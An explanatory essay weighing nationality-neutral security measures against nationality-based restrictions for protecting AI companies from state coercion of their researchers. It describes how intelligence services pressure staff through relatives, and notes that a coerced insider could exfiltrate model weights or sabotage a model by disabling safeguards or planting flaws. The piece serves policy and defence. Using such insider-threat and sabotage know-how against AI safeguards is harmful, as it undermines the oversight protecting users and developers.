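# Whether nationality-neutral measures suffice against state coercion of AI researchers

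## State coercion of AI researchers and the measures proposed against it

State coercion is pressure by a government on a person to act against an employer or a country, through threats to that person or to their relatives, property or freedom to travel. In AI, the worry is that a government will coerce an employee of a company that builds the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, to obtain secrets that took years and a great deal of money to develop. American officials worry most about China. These companies depend on people from abroad, and most leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated in another country. Some have parents, siblings or a spouse living under a government that wants their employer's secrets.

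People who agree that the danger is real disagree about the remedy. Some would rely on nationality-neutral measures, meaning security rules that apply to everyone in a given role whatever their citizenship or origin. These include limits on what any one employee can copy, a safe way to report threats, and help for families in trouble. Others argue that a determined state will get past these measures, and that some nationality-based restrictions, which bar or limit a person's access because of citizenship, nationality or country of birth, remain necessary. Under a middle position, ties-based vetting, companies would decide each person's access based on their actual foreign contacts, relatives, travel and finances.

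A foreign state's leverage over a researcher is only loosely related to the researcher's nationality. A rule based on nationality affects many people whom nobody has threatened, and it can miss a citizen whose mother lives in that state. A rule that applies to everyone avoids both errors but adds no extra protection where the state has the most leverage.

### How coercion works

Intelligence officers begin such an operation by finding out who works on what, using published papers, networking sites or people already in place. *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), describes an example from the aerospace industry. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, had Ji Chaoqun, a student at an American university, collect information on US aerospace engineers whom it might recruit.

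The officers then look for a way to pressure the researcher. Relatives in the home country are the obvious choice, because police can visit a father, an employer can dismiss a sister, and a prosecutor can open a case against either. The officers can also use property, a consulate's power to refuse to renew a passport, or a ban on leaving the country after a visit home.

The approach may come from an officer, an old classmate, or a relative who phones to say that people came by with questions. The first request tends to be small, such as what the team works on, who runs it, or a document that is nearly public. Once the researcher complies, the officers can also threaten to tell the employer, and they ask for more. Public descriptions of this escalation come mostly from paid recruitment, so its role in coercion is partly an inference. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public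 meetings, an FBI official named Rojovsky described how recruiters pay a few hundred or a few thousand dollars for a paper on geopolitics, then try to get classified information or trade secrets from the writer.

One of the best-documented cases of pressure through relatives in a technical field is that of William Sebold, a German-born mechanic who had worked in American aircraft plants and became a US citizen in 1936. He went back to Germany in 1939 to visit his mother. According to the FBI's published history of the case, a Gestapo man approached him on arrival, and some months later another official questioned him about American military aircraft and asked him to return to the United States as a spy. Sebold agreed, fearing reprisals against his family. While applying to replace his stolen passport at the American consulate in Cologne, he told the staff what had happened. He became a double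 agent for the FBI, and the investigation ended in the conviction of 33 members of a German spy ring.

Both sides of the dispute could cite the Sebold case. Supporters of nationality-neutral measures can point out that he was a US citizen, so a citizenship rule would not have excluded him, and that the operation failed because he had somewhere to report it. But he was coerced through family in the country of his birth, and those who consider neutral measures insufficient want security officers to take such ties into account.

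### What is coercion and what is not

Most known cases of states acquiring research through insiders involve no threat. Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted in 2021 of lying to federal authorities about his Chinese affiliations, had a contract worth up to $50,000 a month, according to NCSC. Victor Rocha, an American diplomat, served Cuba for more than four decades, apparently out of conviction. Other people unknowingly give information away in what seems a friendly professional chat, a technique intelligence officers call elicitation. Some steal for themselves. In the best-known prosecution from an AI company, the former Google engineer Linwei Ding took files on Google's AI infrastructure while setting up his own company in China. Prosecutors alleged no threat against Ding or his family.

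These distinctions affect which measures are suitable. Someone who sells secrets will hide the deal because they want it to go through. A coerced person would usually rather get out, so they might report the coercion if offered help, provided that reporting doesn't make matters worse for their relatives. Higher pay does nothing to counter a threat against a relative. In practice the categories also overlap, since an officer can offer a researcher a grant and make a veiled threat against a relative in the same conversation.

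### How much is publicly known

There is no publicly documented case of a government coercing an AI company employee, through relatives or otherwise, into handing over secrets. All claims about how often this happens are therefore inferred from other fields, from what states are able to do, or from classified information that outsiders cannot check.

The public record does contain a good deal of official alarm. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covers a July 2026 House Intelligence Committee hearing where Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that an officer of China's Ministry of State Security today would be looking at frontier model companies. The article mentions no instance of coercion. Mahmood (2026), testifying to another House committee for the America First Policy Institute, described an illicit Chinese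 campaign to acquire American AI capabilities, a much broader charge than coercion. A state can also acquire these capabilities without an insider. Defense One reports that the White House and American companies accuse Chinese firms of distillation, the covert use of an American model's outputs to improve a rival model.

NCSC lists "coercion of information from students and faculty" among the tactics of foreign adversaries, and warns that insiders at universities "can also be manipulated and coerced". But nearly all its examples involve money, hidden contracts, false identities or hacking. The closest to pressure through relatives is a case from Boston, where a Chinese student at a music college threatened a fellow student who had posted fliers supporting democracy in China. He said he would cut off her hands and alert China's security services so that they could target her family there.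 A court sentenced him to nine months in prison in April 2024. The threat was about speech and came from a student, not an officer, but it shows that pressure through relatives is familiar enough for a private person to use.

Officials have also had difficulty measuring the wider problem. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Agency Responses* (2025), the moderator asked what unclassified data existed on cases in which a transfer of knowledge had improved China's capacity to threaten the United States. Charles Durant, who works on counterintelligence at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, replied that such data are hard to provide. The lack of public data is only weak evidence that coercion is rare, since victims have strong reasons to keep quiet and companies have few reasons to publish, but it isn't evidence that coercion is common either.

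### What a state can do to its nationals

Durant made the stronger claim at the same workshop that foreign researchers often cannot decline to take part in collection efforts when their home country's police or internal security services approach them. For China, people who share this view usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask citizens for necessary help. Article 28 sets penalties for obstructing intelligence work, including up to 15 days' detention, and criminal liability where the obstruction is a crime.

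The scope of Article 7 is disputed. American officials have read it as a duty to spy on demand. The Chinese government denies this, and defenders of the narrow reading point to the words "in accordance with law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals. The dispute intensified over Huawei, the telecommunications company. In 2018, Huawei's side submitted an opinion to the US communications regulator from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law could not force the company to plant spyware in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the important question was whether a company could refuse the Chinese state in practice, regardless of the statute.

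Clarke's point seems the more important one for a researcher abroad. An officer does not need Article 7 to pressure a researcher by visiting their parents. The law also applies to Chinese citizens, so it does not cover a researcher who has become an American citizen and lost Chinese citizenship under China's nationality law, but an officer can still visit that researcher's parents in China as easily as before.

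The Chinese government's power to keep people in the country has become much more visible in AI. It has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, senior public researchers and heads of state companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans, though they could still travel. The first public case of stricter control was at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its staff began surrendering their passports shortly after the release of its R1 model, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

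By May 2026 the practice had spread. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. Nobody published a list of the roles covered. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg's sources said the authorities chose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just by employer or rank. The Next Web calls handing over passports an exit ban in practice, applied informally and without court review.

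Formal rules followed in China on 15 September 2026. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) reports that citizens who have committed crimes abroad that endanger national security may be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. The authorities may also bar citizens from leaving for breaking technology import or export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said that the rules target illegal activity and do not affect ordinary travellers.

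Two weeks later the curbs were extended to families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, cites Bloomberg as reporting that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. The restriction was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear how many families it covered. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing the same Bloomberg report, adds that officials plan to expand the list of restricted people over time.

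China's travel curbs show that the state can single out individual AI specialists, control their movements without going to court, and extend that control to a husband or a child. The curbs apply to people who work in China and are meant to keep knowledge in the country, so they are not evidence that China coerces anyone at an American company. According to Bloomberg's analysis, as reported by 黃, some engineers may now have to decide early in their careers whether to go abroad. If many go, more people at foreign companies will have family in China whom the government can stop from leaving.

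Like China, Iran has this kind of reach. It does not recognise a second nationality that its citizens acquire, so its courts treat a visiting dual national as only Iranian. In April 2016 Iranian authorities arrested Ahmadreza Djalali, a disaster medicine specialist who lived in Sweden, while he was visiting Iran. A court later sentenced him to death for spying for Israel. Djalali wrote from prison that the real reason was his refusal to spy for Iran in Europe, and Amnesty International publicised his account. The Iranian authorities maintain that he is guilty. Iran kept him in prison after Sweden made him a citizen in 2018.

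### What a coerced employee could deliver

A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable single target because anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. Weights are large files that few employees have any reason to move, so a company has a fair chance of noticing if someone takes them. Source code is smaller and more employees handle it, so its theft is harder to notice.

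Research ideas are hard to protect because a researcher who knows which of twenty approaches worked can pass that on from memory in a sentence at a family dinner. NCSC's list of what foreign adversaries seek at universities includes practical knowledge and unpublished results, along with passwords and access procedures. States also use office talk about who has money trouble or a sick parent at home to find the next person to pressure.

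An employee may also be able to query an unreleased model. Just Security's 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than public ones, and that testing a model's knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons could itself release controlled information to the tester. A coerced employee could also sabotage a model by switching off its safeguards or planting a flaw in its code.

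### The range of measures

The proposals differ in how much they consider where a person comes from. Those that consider it least apply to all staff. They include access controls, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights, logs of what employees ask internal models, a confidential channel for reporting threats, and practical support for anyone who uses that channel. The most demanding version of these measures corresponds to Security Level 5 on the scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024, meaning protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

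A company can vet employees differently by role and still be neutral about their origin. A Just Security article proposes three levels of vetting based only on an employee's role. For most employees, the company would only check their legal status and whether their names appear on government lists. It would review the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or run weapons-related and cyber evaluations. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face something close to the vetting for a government security clearance. However, the article is about foreign employees, and a company that applied these levels only to them would no longer have a neutral measure.

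In ties-based vetting, the outcome depends on the individual's connections. American arms-export rules already contain a model for it. According to Just Security, section 126.18 of those rules allows certain transfers if the employer screens staff for "substantive contacts" with listed countries: regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, or other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone under this section.

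Licensing by nationality makes the need for permission depend on a person's citizenship. US law already does this for controlled technology by treating its release to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees as well. The licensing rule therefore worked as an exclusion until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

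The strictest measure is exclusion by nationality. According to reporting cited by Just Security, administration officials had earlier raised the idea of barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped it after the industry objected. The arms-export rules already come close to excluding Chinese nationals, with a standing policy of refusing licences. Not everyone in counterintelligence supports exclusion. Durant told the National Academies workshop that neither a ban on all foreign or all Chinese researchers nor the status quo would solve the problem, and suggested a "counterintelligence fence" around a few key technologies.

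Any rule at the restrictive end must also define whom it covers, and the usual terms differ in meaning. Citizenship is legal membership of a state. Nationality mostly means the same thing in law, but in ordinary speech it often means ancestry. American export rules also differ on how to treat people with more than one nationality. The Commerce Department goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the arms-export rules count every citizenship a person has held. Country of birth stays the same even if a person's citizenship changes. In US export law, "foreign person" broadly excludes US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The table applies three such rules, each written with China in mind, to five imaginary employees of an American company.

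| Employee | Chinese citizens | "Foreign persons" | People born in China | Close family in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, born in Chengdu, parents there | covered | covered | covered | yes |
| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, born in Chengdu, parents there | covered | not covered | covered | yes |
| US citizen by naturalisation, born in Chengdu, parents there | not covered | not covered | covered | yes |
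| US citizen born in California, married to someone whose parents live in Chengdu | not covered | not covered | not covered | yes, by marriage |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa, born in Chengdu, whole family now in Toronto | not covered | covered | covered | no |

None of the three rules matches the last column. A ban on Chinese citizens misses the naturalised American, who is in the same position Sebold was in. A rule based on country of birth covers that person, but it also covers the Canadian, who has no close relatives left in China to threaten, and it still misses the Californian with in-laws in Chengdu.

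## The case that nationality-neutral measures are enough

Supporters of nationality-neutral measures think a company should worry about what an employee can reach, and much less about where the employee comes from. In their own terms, the argument runs like this:

1. The harm a coerced employee can do depends on what that employee can reach, so a company should limit what anyone can reach.
2. If no single employee can deliver the asset, a state gains little by coercing one.
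3. Employees who expect support and not punishment will report an approach early.
4. States also use money, ideology, deception and hacking, and they recruit citizens, so a company needs controls on everyone anyway.
5. Once a company has those controls, a nationality rule adds little protection and costs a great deal.

Conclusion: a company that applies these measures to everyone does not need nationality-based restrictions.

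Different people hold different parts of this argument, and some of them would stop short of the conclusion.

### The exchange between Brundage and Zhang

Foreign staff at American AI companies had reason to be anxious in June 2026. Just Security cites a report that the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had revived fears of a crackdown across the industry. In a public exchange that month, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said basic security should come first and called discrimination counterproductive. Susan Zhang, an AI researcher formerly at Meta, objected to the premise of coercion.

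Brundage's position is compatible with believing that states coerce researchers. Calling nationality rules "counterproductive" goes further than calling them "unnecessary". It implies that they leave the company less secure than having no such rules, perhaps because employees who feel under suspicion stop reporting threats. If that is right, nationality rules are a mistake even where neutral measures fall short.

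The coercion premise faces a factual objection, that nobody has publicly documented a case at an AI company, and a moral one, that it makes suspects of people who have done nothing wrong. The factual objection has limited force, because Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, describes China as using both carrots and sticks on AI researchers. If coercion of company staff did turn out to be negligible, companies would still want access controls against hackers and thieves, but they would have no reason to treat foreign researchers as a special risk.

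### Limiting what anyone can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, a standard rule in computer security, each person's account should open only what their job requires. A company might also prevent anyone from copying model weights alone. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a threatened employee gives in without telling anyone 30 per cent of the time. A state that needs only one employee then succeeds at that rate. If three people must approve every copy and the state has to threaten each separately, all three give in silently just under 3 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Otherwise, at least one refuses or reports the threat, and the state risks exposing its operation.

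This assumes that the approvers check. If two of them approve whatever a colleague sends, the state again needs to coerce only one person. The state also chooses whom to threaten, and it will look for the people most likely to give in.

Limits on file access do not protect what people say aloud. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*, Washington Post, 2026). The report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), notes that he faced no charge of foreign espionage and that the government had not said whether he acted alone. If the allegation is true, file permissions would not have stopped him. A rule about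 "foreign persons" would not have stopped him either, because he was a permanent resident, but a ban on all non-citizens would have kept him out.

### Judging people by their conduct

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, made a detailed case for rules based on conduct in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, had asked it whether other countries were exploiting the openness of that research. Most of the concern was about China, but JASON took a largely "nation-agnostic" approach to solutions. It sorted foreign influence into reward, deception, coercion and theft. Coercion, in its account, includes threats to withdraw a scholarship, loss of privileges or social standing for a scholar's family, and laws that oblige citizens to help their country's intelligence services.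 JASON heard reports of coercion from American intelligence agencies but could not establish how often it happens.

Its main defence was disclosure. Researchers would declare their affiliations, foreign funding and any duty to report to a sponsor abroad, and institutions would treat concealment like faked data. This works well when the state's leverage is a secret. If a recruitment contract forbids a researcher to mention it, the sponsor can threaten to expose them, but that threat loses most of its force once the university has seen the contract. Disclosure helps much less when police have visited a researcher's parents, because the implied threat is to the family.

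The penalty for concealment can also discourage reporting. If a researcher hid a contract years ago and the sponsor now uses it to blackmail them, they risk their career by coming forward. A company that wants researchers to report blackmail early would have to be lenient about late disclosure, but JASON's comparison of concealment to faking data suggests treating it severely.

JASON wrote that immigrants from China "should be judged on their personal actions and not by profiling" based on what their government does. It also thought restricting the number of foreign students would probably do the United States more harm than good. The Association of American Universities welcomed the report and urged policymakers to balance security against the free exchange of knowledge and the flow of foreign talent. JASON's own rules were not perfectly neutral, because foreign scholars, unlike American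 staff, would have to declare the courses they had taken and any conditions their home country had set on their studying abroad.

The follow-up, JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), kept the same themes but urged more caution about working with research organisations in China. It advised NSF to identify sensitive projects case by case, because two projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks, and to keep protections proportionate to the risk and the cost. An AI company could likewise guard its model weights heavily without restricting work it plans to publish.

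Both reports are about research that is normally published, unlike an AI company's secrets. In its 2019 report, JASON favoured classification ("high walls") for the narrow areas that do need protection, and clearances for classified work normally go only to US citizens. JASON is therefore a good authority for judging people by their conduct, but it lends little support to the claim that neutral measures are enough to protect model weights.

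### Other routes to the same secrets

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed cyber intrusions, insiders and distillation among the weak points of American AI companies. Recruiters also target citizens. In June 2026 the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that China was using LinkedIn and similar sites to recruit people with access to government and military secrets, through methods such as fake profiles and fraudulent job adverts (Bittner 2026, *The CyberWire Daily Podcast 6.4.26*). Most people with that kind of access are citizens of the country they serve, so a citizenship rule would not cover them.

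Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that three US agencies, including the FBI, accuse AI companies based in China of distilling American models. Neither internal access controls nor a nationality rule for staff would stop distillation.

Limiting what each account can do protects against both hackers and coerced employees, because an intruder with an engineer's login can do much of what the engineer can do. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a China-aligned group that impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts. The victims were outside the companies, but the same trick could work on an engineer. A company would therefore want account limits even if no state threatened its employees' families.

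The other routes may not stay open, however. As companies get better at keeping hackers out, states have more reason to go through an employee.

### What a nationality rule adds and costs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, by a former White House official for research security, argues for protecting sensitive information rather than excluding people because of their affiliations. When an agency refuses to fund a researcher because of foreign ties, the researcher still has the idea and has a reason to take it elsewhere. Its main example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States detained and deported him in the 1950s, fearing that he supported the Chinese Communist Party, and he went on to build China's ballistic missile and space programmes.

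Qian's case is better evidence about acting on suspicion of one man than about nationality rules. How far it applies to an AI company also depends on timing, because an employee the company removes after three years leaves with three years of its secrets, while someone it never hired takes only their talent elsewhere. The author also concedes that once information is classified, who handles it matters as much as how they handle it.

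AI companies also stress the harm of losing foreign talent, though they have a commercial interest in hiring freely. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" in April 2026 and asked that they get a faster route to citizenship. Lohn, who has no such interest, also thinks China has gained from American policies that repelled foreign talent. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), an article about spying allegations around Nvidia's chief executive, warns more generally that overreaction can weaken the ecosystem that security policies are meant to defend.

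Civil rights groups object to nationality-based restrictions on different grounds, which would hold even if the restrictions worked. The Asian Law Caucus' *Trump's New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans' Core Values* condemns restrictions on Chinese students and scholars as contrary to fairness and freedom.

### Coming first and being enough

The claim that neutral measures are enough is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that they should come first. They are enough only if they reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so that no measures based on nationality are needed.

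The weak claim is very plausible. A company that bars Chinese citizens but lets any other engineer copy the weights to a laptop has done little to protect them. Someone who favours nationality-based restrictions could agree and add the restrictions afterwards. Brundage's call for basic security first is a version of the weak claim, and his remark about discrimination is a separate argument against nationality rules. JASON concluded in 2019 that research integrity could handle "many" of the problems of foreign influence, not that it could handle all of them. The strong claim therefore goes further than most of the people its supporters would cite.

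### Controls that nobody has finished building

One objection is that the argument compares a nationality rule with controls that do not exist yet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the leading companies measured their security against "random tech startups" and could barely keep out amateur hackers. They have done more since, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies. But companies still hiring for this in November 2026 have probably not finished improving their security. Former officials told the July hearing covered by Defense One that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, so the government may not be able to fill the gap either.

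The objection is correct that the argument barely covers the years before the controls are ready. But a nationality rule requires many of the same controls. To keep some employees from accessing the model weights, a company has to know who has access, block particular people, and detect when a colleague gives them a copy. A company that can do this for Chinese citizens can do it for all its employees.

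A company can also cut access quickly without asking about passports. It might reduce the number of people who can reach the weights from 200 to the 20 whose jobs require it. A state would then have 20 people to target, and removing those with close family under its control could lower the risk further. So during this period, the case against a temporary restriction has to rest on its drawbacks, including the chance that people it drives out will not come back.

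### How much risk is acceptable

The strong claim also needs a stated level of acceptable risk, because all five premises could be true and the remaining danger could still be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that neutral controls cut the yearly chance of losing the weights through a coerced employee from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and that adding a nationality rule would cut it to 1.8 per cent. The rule would add little, consistent with the argument. But 2 per cent a year comes to about 18 per cent over ten years, which a government might find intolerable, and the rule would lower that only to about 17 per cent.

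JASON advised in 2019 that a response should be proportionate to the threat and to the reliability of the intelligence about it. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish how much protection is enough. SL5 is closer to a usable standard because it is defined by the attacker a company must withstand. The right level of protection also depends on the asset. Weights lose much of their value once a better model comes out, while a training method may stay useful for years.

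If neutral measures don't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, a company can still tighten the controls on everyone, which would also cover a naturalised American with parents in Chengdu. But tighter controls can slow work and raise costs. The Federation of American Scientists article retells Richard Feynman's story about the Manhattan Project, in which the staff separating uranium at Oak Ridge weren't told the physics behind their work because it was secret, and production ran into trouble until Feynman and others persuaded the government to share it. The article also quotes JASON's 2024 estimate that access controls could roughly double the cost of a university research programme of $1–3 million a year. If the acceptable risk is low enough, a company has to choose between slowing down its whole staff and shutting out part of it, and the strong claim for neutral measures holds only if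 slowing everyone down does less harm.

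## The case that some nationality-based restrictions remain necessary

Even a company willing to slow down its whole staff has no control over what police do to an employee's parents abroad. Supporters of nationality-based restrictions build their case on that limit. Put as strongly as possible, it goes:

1. A state has far more leverage over people whose relatives and legal status it controls than over anyone else.
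2. No employer can protect relatives who live under that state, so support fails where the threat is worst.
3. Someone who fears for a parent may not report an approach.
4. AI companies do not yet have controls strong enough to make a coerced employee harmless.
5. A single loss could be irreversible, so even a crude filter on the most sensitive roles is worth its cost.

Conclusion: companies should close at least some jobs to nationals of the states most likely to use coercion.

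The first four premises describe a danger, and the fifth proposes a remedy. That remedy follows only if nationality identifies the vulnerable people well enough and checking people one by one would not do better. Few people publicly defend the whole argument as applied to AI companies. Those who describe the danger at these companies in most detail tend to recommend other remedies, and the senators who have called for an outright ban were writing about government laboratories.

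### Gladstone AI's investigation

The fullest public account of coercion as a threat to American AI companies is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published by Gladstone AI, a small firm that has advised the US government on AI risks. The report examines how the government could run and protect a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. Harris and Harris spent a year on it and interviewed over 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. They left most interviewees unnamed and blacked out parts of the text.

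They write that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of national policy, and pressures them through family, money and other ties to the mainland. According to intelligence professionals they interviewed, the pressure usually starts with something minor, such as limits on a relative's healthcare or career. It can escalate to seizing property, imprisoning relatives and physically intimidating people in the United States. A former national security executive told them about a power cut that took a Berkeley dormitory offline. The executive said the Chinese students panicked because they had to check in at set times, and feared that if they didn't, a mother might not get her insulin or a brother might not get permission to travel.

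A senior researcher at one AI company told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at such companies were foreign-born and a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. Several former defence and intelligence officers said that China puts ethnicity before citizenship when choosing targets. Harris and Harris conclude that China's pressure also reaches some US citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or money in China.

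They recommend intensive vetting rather than a ban on Chinese nationals. Vetting would include asking where relatives live and cross-checking travel histories, followed by continuous monitoring that could extend to employees' personal phones and laptops. They also want a faster clearance process that draws on more sources, and an executive order letting AI companies hire and dismiss people based on the results. To bring in talent from abroad, they suggest greatly expanding Limited Access Authorization, which lets national laboratories give some non-citizens limited access to classified information. They accept that some able researchers will not pass.

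Their conclusions go further than their evidence. They write in their summary that a "large fraction" of researchers at leading American AI companies are Chinese nationals, but they cite only one researcher's impression and give no count. The dormitory story passed from a resident assistant to counterintelligence staff to the executive before it reached them, and it concerns students. They report non-public cases in which China acquired unpublished Google research, but they don't say that anyone was coerced. Their discussion of personnel contains no specific case of China coercing an AI company's employee. They may still be right, since intelligence officers can rarely publish their cases. But a reader cannot tell how many of the 100 interviewees described this kind of pressure, or how they knew of it.

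### Families, silence and unfinished controls

The second premise is hard to dispute. A company can pay a lawyer or replace a sister's lost salary, which may be enough while the threat is mild. It can't stop a prosecutor in Chengdu from opening a case. If it offers to move the sister abroad, the authorities can refuse to let her leave.

It is much less certain whether frightened people report coercion. William Sebold did, but the public knows about him because he reported it, and people who comply quietly leave no record. Staying silent may also be sensible, because if the company responds to a report by moving the employee to another team, the officer may guess why and punish the family.

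Harris and Harris offer some direct testimony for the fourth premise. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two security flaws that went unfixed for months, one of which would have let any employee copy model weights off the company's servers undetected. The account dates from early 2025 or before, and they acknowledge that most companies had improved somewhat. The government has been slow too. Defense One reports that the White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it ordered for quantum technology. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the July 2026 hearing that counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms.

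The claim that a loss could be irreversible is strongest for ideas, because nobody can take an idea back. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight might make training a leading model ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Yet the example they give is a set of techniques that DeepSeek used and then published. If a rival can find a secret for itself within a year, the owner loses up to a year's lead when it is stolen. That loss may matter enormously, especially if the year is decisive, but it isn't permanent in the way the claim suggests.

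### The senators' letters

On 13 January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republicans wrote to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, about the Genesis Mission. This federal programme uses the Energy Department's national laboratories to advance American AI. The signatories asked Wright to bar Chinese nationals from "any national laboratory site, information, or technology" (Senator Cotton's office, 2026).

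The senators argued that individual vetting is not enough. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, they wrote that Chinese nationals arrive faster than the department can vet them, and that checks may miss ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Their most important point, reported by The Washington Times (2026), is that even scientists with no apparent link to the Chinese government "can be compelled in one way or another" to hand over what they have learned. Vetting normally looks for something in a person's past, so it would miss a loyal scientist who is coerced next year through a police visit to their father.

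This is the best available support for the assumption that individual checks won't do better. But vetting can also look for leverage. Scientists may be able to hide that they belong to a party with 98 million members, but they would find it harder to hide close relatives. Capacity is also less of a problem for an AI company that needs to vet a few dozen people closely, not thousands. The senators went well beyond their own argument when they wrote that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP", because the fact that some people can be compelled does not mean that all of them will be.

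Cotton wrote to Wright again in June 2026, this time with Senator Mike Lee. According to *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (IANS, 2026), the senators asked how the department's security rules accounted for China's National Intelligence Law and why Chinese nationals still worked alongside American scientists. They also asked whether the department would cap Chinese nationals' participation in unclassified research, and whether it had assessed how concentrated these nationals were in particular laboratories or programmes.

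Concentration could matter for coercion because two-person approval is a weaker safeguard if the same state can threaten both people's families. A company could reduce that risk by choosing approvers with different ties, without excluding anyone. But Cotton and Lee mostly treated the number of Chinese nationals with access as evidence of harm, and described them as "infiltrating" the laboratories. That number shows how many people China might try to pressure, not how many it has pressured or how many gave in.

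### What lawmakers and witnesses have asked of AI companies

In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks raised similar concerns in letters to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they were concerned about insider access as well as hacking. They asked how many Chinese nationals can access model weights and which roles, if any, the company considers too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold (Senator Banks's office, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The senators did not propose closing any role to Chinese nationals, but they clearly thought a company might do so.

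In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American companies and research institutions, including universities, took their first degrees in China. He said the vast majority of them were "likely" Chinese nationals, who have little choice but to comply with China's intelligence law. He inferred their nationality, because the 38 per cent comes from a 2022 survey of where people studied. His remedies were also nationality-neutral: minimum security standards for AI developers, staged attacks by the National Security Agency to find weaknesses, and protection for whistleblowers.

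Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, asked Congress to consider removing legal barriers to intensive vetting and monitoring, which she thought state employment law might discourage. She wanted a "scalpel" to identify the individuals who should not have access, and rejected a "sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that at a House hearing in June, some witnesses described decades of Chinese technology theft while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

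Much of the apparent agreement among these warnings also goes back to one set of mostly anonymous interviews. Mahmood cites Gladstone for the claim that states regularly steal model weights, and Grassley and Banks relied on an April 2025 report whose findings match Gladstone's.

### How much a restriction would cover

A company that hires no Chinese nationals keeps them away from its model weights, code and informal staff conversations, but it also turns away people who would never have had access to secrets. The fifth premise does not support such a ban, because it concerns only the most sensitive roles. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was broader than such a ban because it covered nationals of every foreign country, but narrower because it applied to only two models.

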